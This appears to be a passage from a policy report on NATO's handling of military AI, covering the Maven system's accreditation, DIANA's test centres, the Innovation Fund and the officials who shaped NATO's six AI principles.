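Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. It met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and gained full security accreditation for classified networks, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). Security accreditation covers whether a system keeps secrets safe, and would not normally measure how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

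Very little is public about any assessment against the six principles. In its announcement, NCIA promised that commanders would be able to use AI "safely and securely", but did not mention the principles, the review board or any assessment. NATO may well have carried out the risk or impact assessment that it promised in 2021, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcement.

Such an assessment would have been difficult. The reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined use cases, but Maven is closer to a platform. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) compares it to a smartphone, to which users can add as many apps as they like. In March 2026, a year after the purchase, Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander of a headquarters that was about to receive Maven, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". This suggests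 that Maven did not yet have a settled list of uses, though he presumably meant it as praise. The natural solution is to assess every app separately, and again whenever the app or the model behind it changes. That would mean a lot of paperwork for the NATO team responsible for Maven, which has eight people, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

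By the end of November 2026, Maven was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, and Forces News reported that NATO expected to extend it to the whole Enterprise. Colonel Arnel David of the US Army, who directs the Maven team, told the outlet that his difficulty was with middle-ranking officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Poland has signed its own contract for Maven (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). NATO's self-assessment rule therefore covers the software in Belgium, but Poland can choose whether to use the board's tools.

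### DIANA and its test centres

DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, is a NATO agency that helps young companies turn new technology into something armed forces can use. Allied leaders agreed to create it in June 2021, and foreign ministers endorsed its charter in April 2022. DIANA opened its first regional office, at Imperial College London, in March 2023.

DIANA works mainly through challenge programmes. It publishes a defence or security problem and invites companies to propose dual-use technology that might solve it. The companies it selects join an accelerator programme, which gives them funding, mentoring and access to DIANA's network of sites and laboratories. The first three challenges opened in June 2023 and drew more than 1,300 applicants. DIANA chose 44 companies that November.

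In March 2024 DIANA expanded its network from 11 accelerator sites to 23 and from 90 test centres to 182, spread over 28 Allied countries. NATO's timeline gives no later count. The figures cover all of DIANA's technologies, from energy to quantum sensors, with no separate count of the centres that can test AI.

The centres matter for the principles because the 2024 revision gave them a role in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Allies want test facilities to try out AI applications under varied technical, procedural and operational conditions, and NATO would then use that experience to recommend good practice in testing and certification.

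A centre's staff could give the ship-finding tool images of rough seas or deliberately altered pictures and count the ships it misses. They could check whether it performs worse in some regions than in others. They could also have a naval officer use it and see whether the officer notices a warning and manages to switch the tool off. These tests would produce evidence on reliability, governability and bias that does not depend on the project owner's opinion.

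Other principles are harder to test in a laboratory. No experiment will show whether an admiral has accepted responsibility for acting on the tool's output, and whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time. Tests also need a pass mark. If a test centre finds that the tool misses 8% of ships in fog, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable for a search-and-rescue mission or for a missile strike. A process standard would not set the pass mark, and neither the board's public terms nor the 2024 summary assigns that decision to anyone.

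Test results also go out of date. Breaking Defense pointed out that machine learning is harder to test than hardware because some algorithms change as they take in new data, often in ways that their programmers cannot follow. A certificate for one version may therefore be little guide to how the system behaves a few months later.

NATO describes the growth of DIANA's network in its timeline but mentions no test of an AI system against the six principles. Individual centres may have published their own results. NATO has since begun to add a second set of test sites, the Innovation Ranges. Six Allies (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) signed a letter of intent for them in June 2025, and Finland's range held the first event, a demonstration for NATO's land command, that December.

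### The NATO Innovation Fund

NATO leaders agreed to create DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund at the same summit, and both support start-ups working on dual-use technology. DIANA runs competitions and a training programme, while the fund has EUR 1 billion to invest in companies in the hope of a return.

DIANA belongs to the whole Alliance, while Allies could choose whether to pay into the fund. In October 2021, 17 Allies signed up to design the fund. The number had risen to 22 by the Madrid summit in June 2022, and reached 24 when Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The fund appointed its investment team in the summer of 2023. NATO (2026) reported that the fund's leaders met the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026 to discuss how to strengthen defence innovation.

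DIANA and the fund can apply the principles at different stages. DIANA works with a company while its product is still taking shape, when a log or an off switch is easy to add. The fund, whose investment policy includes the principles, can apply them when it decides whether to invest. Neither route would have covered Maven, which NATO bought directly from a large, established supplier.

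## The officials who led the work

One division of NATO's International Staff did much of the preparation for the AI strategy, the review board and DIANA, which member governments then approved. David van Weel, a Dutch official, ran the division as Assistant Secretary General from November 2020 to July 2024. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a Danish diplomat, succeeded him in September 2024.

### What an Assistant Secretary General can do

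An Assistant Secretary General can propose a policy, have staff draft it, look for wording that every government will accept and defend the result in public, but he cannot adopt it or make an Ally's army follow it. Defence ministers agreed the strategy in 2021, and a year later NATO announced the review board as their decision too. Van Weel's official biography, NATO's *David van Weel* (2024), describes roles that can be influential but don't involve taking the decisions. He was the Secretary General's "primary advisor" on technology, his liaison officer for DIANA and NATO's observer at the board of the NATO Innovation Fund.

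Officials get much of their influence from making the first proposal. In June 2022 Nikos Loutas, then NATO's head of data and AI policy, told a London conference that NATO was considering a board or committee to look at how the principles worked in particular use cases, TechInformed reported. Ministers set up the review board that October. Loutas seemed to have in mind a body that would examine actual systems, but the board mainly writes toolkits. Governments may have narrowed the idea, or he may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders can rarely tell which official or government is responsible for a given sentence without seeing the drafts.

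The division has had three names in this period. It was called Emerging Security Challenges until January 2024, when it became Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber, according to the Dutch government's official CV, *David van Weel* (2024). "Hybrid" here refers to hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. Ellermann-Kingombe took over when the division had that name, and his title is now Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation.

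The title no longer includes the word "innovation", and it is not clear who now does that work. His official biography, NATO's *Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe*, still describes him as the main adviser on "maintaining NATO's innovative edge", but the same sentence appears in van Weel's biography, so it may be left over. The profile in RUSI's *Recording*, which accompanies a talk he gave to the London defence institute, lists only cyber defence, digital transformation and hybrid resilience among his current duties. NATO's *Managing Director DIANA* (2026), a job advertisement for the head of DIANA, refers to NATO's "industry and innovation agenda", which suggests that the staff who deal with the arms industry now handle innovation.

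AI policy seems to have moved closer to the people who run NATO's computer systems. In May 2024 it still belonged to the Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division, which Nguyen named on her slides, with the Data Policy Unit's mailbox as the contact address. The Digital Policy Committee now leads on AI among the Allies' committees. Manfred Boudreaux-Dehmer, NATO's first chief information officer, said in *Leading the Digital Charge*, a 2024 interview, that its members represent the IT leadership of the 32 Allies and that many are the chief information officers of their defence ministries. They should be good at getting systems to work together securely, but it is less clear that they are the right people to judge how a targeting tool treats civilians.

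### David van Weel at NATO

Van Weel began his career as a naval officer on frigates, then moved to the Dutch defence ministry, where he worked on operations in Afghanistan and Libya and on nuclear policy. From 2016 to 2020 he advised the prime minister, Mark Rutte, who became NATO's Secretary General in 2024. When van Weel arrived at NATO, the alliance's leaders had already made AI a priority and the Data Policy Unit existed. He inherited the project from Antonio Missiroli, according to Wikipedia's *David van Weel*. Ministers agreed the strategy eleven months after he arrived.

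His own part is clearest in his public presentation of the strategy, which he introduced on 7 December 2021 in a webinar at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said Western militaries were "late to the party". Companies had developed AI first, he argued, so governments were regulating it only "after the broad use and misuse of technology", and armed forces that simply adopted commercial products risked unforeseen consequences. He wanted governments involved from the start, "not to militarize" new technologies but to understand what they meant for security. He rejected the idea of keeping AI out of defence altogether, comparing it to reserving the steam engine for commercial use.

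He also wanted to "bridge a gap of distrust". He said people on panels often told him that they didn't trust the military with AI. He replied that NATO was "a trusted user" because all its members subscribed to democratic values. He added that principles "need to be verifiable as well", from the first idea to delivery, and described test centres alongside universities where Allies could check their AI against common standards. The promise of verification is a much better argument than the appeal to democratic values, because a democracy can buy a faulty targeting tool as easily as any other state, and its values won't help it find the fault.

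NATO published a summary of the strategy, and even that was unusual for the alliance. "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot," van Weel said. He hoped that thirty democracies could push industry towards their standards and eventually influence those of the wider world, which would be hard to do with a secret text.

But he warned against regulating too much. His example was a swarm of AI-guided drones attacking a city or its water supply, which he said NATO could not stop without AI of its own. This is a good reason not to ban defensive AI, but it is much less relevant to how strictly to test it, since a defensive system that mistakes an airliner for a drone also endangers the city.

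Van Weel's division also worked on DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. In May 2024, he explained the thinking behind them to Hawser in *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?* (2024). NATO wanted both bodies "at a reasonable distance" from headquarters and its procedures and politics, but linked to the armed forces that might use the products. As liaison officer, Van Weel was one of the links to headquarters.

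In the same interview, Van Weel gave his fullest account of why armed forces adopt new technology slowly. He said governments had cut their research spending and left universities and start-ups to find private money, so the best new technology was now aimed at the global commercial market. Defence ministries were organised around ships, tanks and fighter jets, which take about 10 years to decide on and another 10 to 15 to roll out, and then have to last for 25 to 40. Budgets were often full for 15 years ahead, which left no money for new products. He still wanted the expensive hardware, but he also wanted equipment that forces could "procure today, use tomorrow, and then throw away in six months", as Ukraine does with drones.

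He thought culture would be the hardest thing to change, but pointed out that Allied forces had adapted quickly to roadside bombs in Afghanistan. The comparison only partly supports his case, because soldiers in Afghanistan could see the threat every day, while officials in a peacetime ministry mostly see the risk of wasting money.

Disposable equipment is also hard to reconcile with the principle of reliability. If certification takes a year, it will come too late for a drone that lasts six months. The process standard that the review board was supposed to write might solve this, because it would not apply to each product separately. Hawser's article does not mention the principles.

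Van Weel left NATO on 2 July 2024, about a week before the leaders endorsed the revised strategy. Nguyen had already announced a revision "with a focus on accelerating responsible adoption" in slides from May, so most of the drafting presumably took place under van Weel.

### Van Weel as a Dutch minister

He went straight into the Dutch government as Minister of Justice and Security. According to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, he was foreign minister from 5 September 2025 to 23 February 2026 and then returned to the justice ministry. The Government of the Netherlands' *Members of the government* lists him as the current Minister of Justice and Security.

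As foreign minister, van Weel told an AI conference in Eindhoven on 13 November that using AI in security was "a necessity" (*How to trust AI on the battlefield*, 2025). He argued from the history of the tank. Britain and France were the first to use it in battle but did not think its use through, he said, while Germany did, with results that everyone saw at the start of the Second World War. He had visited Ukraine a few weeks earlier, and said that AI had helped it cut procurement times for defence equipment from two years to a few days. The tank story supports his point about adoption, but it is at least as much about learning to use a weapon well, since by his own account the countries that had it first got less out of it.

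He sounded more worried about AI in the speech than he had in his remarks of 2021. He spoke of autonomous systems that might take over critical infrastructure or produce biochemical weapons, and asked who would be responsible for decisions about life and death. He also mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly profiled recipients as fraudsters. The scandal counts against his earlier claim that democracies are trusted users, since a democratic government did the harm. He said Europe's dependence on the United States and China "at all levels of the AI value chain" had major implications for its security.

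He said Dutch policy was to "accelerate safely". He wanted rules narrow enough not to hinder innovation but strict enough to keep it ethical, and complained that Brussels sometimes acted like "a Silicon Valley of regulation". His one concrete condition was that there must always be interaction between humans and machines. NATO's principle of governability also refers to interaction. Both fall short of requiring human control, because a person who presses "accept" two hundred times an hour is still interacting with the machine.

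Van Weel answered the question of how to trust military AI without mentioning NATO or its six principles. His examples of international work on responsible military AI were UN resolutions and REAIM, a series of talks on the subject that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. A Dutch foreign minister would naturally promote Dutch initiatives, but Van Weel had himself introduced NATO's principles publicly four years earlier.

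### Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe

Ellermann-Kingombe advised the Danish prime minister on foreign affairs, security and defence from 2019 to 2024, a job much like the one van Weel held before joining NATO. Before that, he was a European Commission spokesman and Denmark's ambassador to Afghanistan. NATO lists him as Assistant Secretary General from September 2024 to the present, and he has also been Special Coordinator for Hybrid Threats since 2025.

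In public he has talked mostly about networks and how to defend them. His talk at RUSI was about cloud computing, in which organisations use shared data centres, often owned by large technology companies, instead of their own machines. Shared systems could help the Allies pool intelligence and work faster, but each government wants to keep control of its sensitive data. This affects AI too, because a common tool can only analyse the data that governments let it use.

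On AI itself, he has stressed the speed of cyber attacks. He told TVP World, a Polish broadcaster, that new tools could cut the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it "from maybe weeks to maybe just hours". Defenders would then have perhaps minutes to fix a flaw after finding it. He added that private companies own much of the infrastructure at risk, and that NATO was building a cyber centre to bring them together with the Allies.

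If he is right about the minutes, people will not be able to approve every repair, and NATO will have to decide in advance what its defensive software may do alone. That decision concerns the principle of governability, although TVP World does not report him discussing the principles. Van Weel spent much of his time persuading sceptics that the armed forces could use AI responsibly, and persuading the armed forces to buy it. His successor talks about AI more as part of the threat. Some of the difference may be personal, but the job has also changed, and an official in charge of cyber defence will naturally talk about cyber attacks.

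### The policy staff

Edward Hunter Christie and Zoe Stanley-Lockman, who worked on policy below van Weel's level, explained the 2021 strategy in NATO Review, the Alliance's own magazine. The strategy is close to the flexible baseline that Stanley-Lockman had recommended shortly before ministers agreed to it, but many governments wanted the same thing, so the similarity does not prove that she was its source.

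Of the officials, Loutas most often explained how the principles would work in practice. He has a doctorate in the semantic web and data analytics and had previously worked for the European Commission and in the private sector. At the London conference in 2022 he said that NATO wanted "AI for today and not just AI for tomorrow", and listed uses from analysing cyber threats to monitoring what people were saying online. Some of these uses were only experiments, while others were meant to become military capabilities. He was also looking at software that could detect bias or stress-test a model, and said that NATO could not develop standards on its own and only for its own use.

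He later became director for innovation. According to the Warsaw Security Forum's *Nikos Loutas*, his tasks there included speeding up the adoption of technology and developing policy on AI. Giving both tasks to one person has some merit, because people who never have to deliver anything tend to write unusable rules. But when the two tasks conflict, that person has to resolve the conflict himself.

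In her May 2024 talk, Nguyen, who advised on data and AI, described AI as "still a black box", which affected the trust of commanders, users and the public. She also said that the technology was outpacing both the rules and organisations' ability to adopt it. One of the ways she listed to accelerate responsible adoption was to "request assessments" of AI applications, wording that suggests assessments did not yet happen automatically.

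Boudreaux-Dehmer, the chief information officer, had more direct control over NATO's own technology. He took the job in 2021 with a mandate to bring coherence to the systems of more than 50 NATO entities. In his 2024 interview he said that NATO was running pilots with ChatGPT, translation and cyber security. He also said that "we also carefully examine outcomes to check for unconscious bias" and for patterns in data that make no sense. NATO officials have rarely said in public that anyone checks what the Alliance's AI produces. He did not say who does the checking, how often or what they have found.

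### An unnamed chair

NATO does not appear to have published the name of anyone who has chaired the review board. The NATO summary of the board's terms and the announcements of its creation and first meeting name nobody. The chair could be one of the national nominees or a member of the International Staff. In practice van Weel and Loutas spoke for the board, but both have since left the posts they held then, so a journalist or start-up that wants to know what became of the certification standard has no obvious person to ask. NATO may have had no particular reason for leaving the name out, since many of its committees work out of public view, but naming the chair would have been an easy first step towards the board's first aim of building trust, including with the public.

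### The leadership of DIANA

DIANA is governed by a board of directors, with a chair and one representative from each Ally, and a managing director runs the staff. In January 2023, Decker (2023) reported in *McQuiston elected to chair NATO's innovation effort* that the Allies had elected Barbara McQuiston, the Pentagon's deputy chief technology officer for science and technology, as the first chair. She had spent almost a decade at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and soon left her Pentagon post to chair the board full-time. The Pentagon then made Jeffrey Singleton the American representative, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Announces U. S. Representative to NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator* (2023).

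The chair's duties included developing the board's rules and procedures. Douglas Lute, a former US ambassador to NATO, thought she could largely define the role herself because she had no predecessor. In DefenseScoop's *Tech leader leaving Pentagon role to chair new NATO innovation accelerator*, he said he would be watching DIANA's connection with NCIA, NATO's technology buyer. Without that connection, he suggested, DIANA could produce interesting technologies that the Alliance never bought. Michael Williams, a NATO scholar at Syracuse University, saw the choice of an American as partly "a signal about where the driving force is coming from".

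Her successor is Dennis Gyllensporre of Sweden. The board elected him in September 2024, about six months after his country joined NATO, and he took over on 1 January 2025, according to the Swedish Defence University's *New Chairman of NATO Diana's Board* (2024). He is a retired lieutenant general who commanded the UN force in Mali for three years, and he teaches political science at the university. Nordic Defence Sector gives his term as 2025 to 2026, so it ends this month unless the Allies extend it.

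The managing director's post has been less settled. Professor Deeph Chana, the first to hold it, left in June 2025. *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* (Sraders, 2025) described his departure as quiet and reported it alongside turnover at the NATO Innovation Fund, where three of the five original partners had also left. James Appathurai replaced him as interim managing director on 1 July 2025. Appathurai had been deputy to the Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber, so a headquarters official now ran a body that NATO had placed at a distance from headquarters. He promised "more defence, more NATO and more rapid adoption".

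Under Appathurai, DIANA announced a 2026 programme with more than 200 test centres and 16 accelerator sites, down from 23 in 2024, according to NATO DIANA. In December 2025 he said that DIANA had a mandate to work with Ukraine, its first with a country outside NATO, which would let Ukrainian companies visit its test centres (Kyiv Security Forum, *Appathurai hopes for DIANA to cooperate with Ukraine*, 2025). He expected a quick agreement, but DIANA and Ukraine signed one almost eleven months later, on 29 October 2026. NATO (2026) announced that it would allow them to develop and test technologies together.

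NATO advertised for a permanent managing director in the summer of 2026, with applications due by 17 August and selection expected in October. It does not appear to have announced an appointment. The Secretary General appoints the managing director, who answers to the board and leads about 90 people in London, Tallinn and Halifax. The first challenge listed in the advertisement is getting armed forces to adopt what the start-ups make. The advertisement mentions AI only in a warning that NATO will reject any application written with its help, and it does not mention the six principles.
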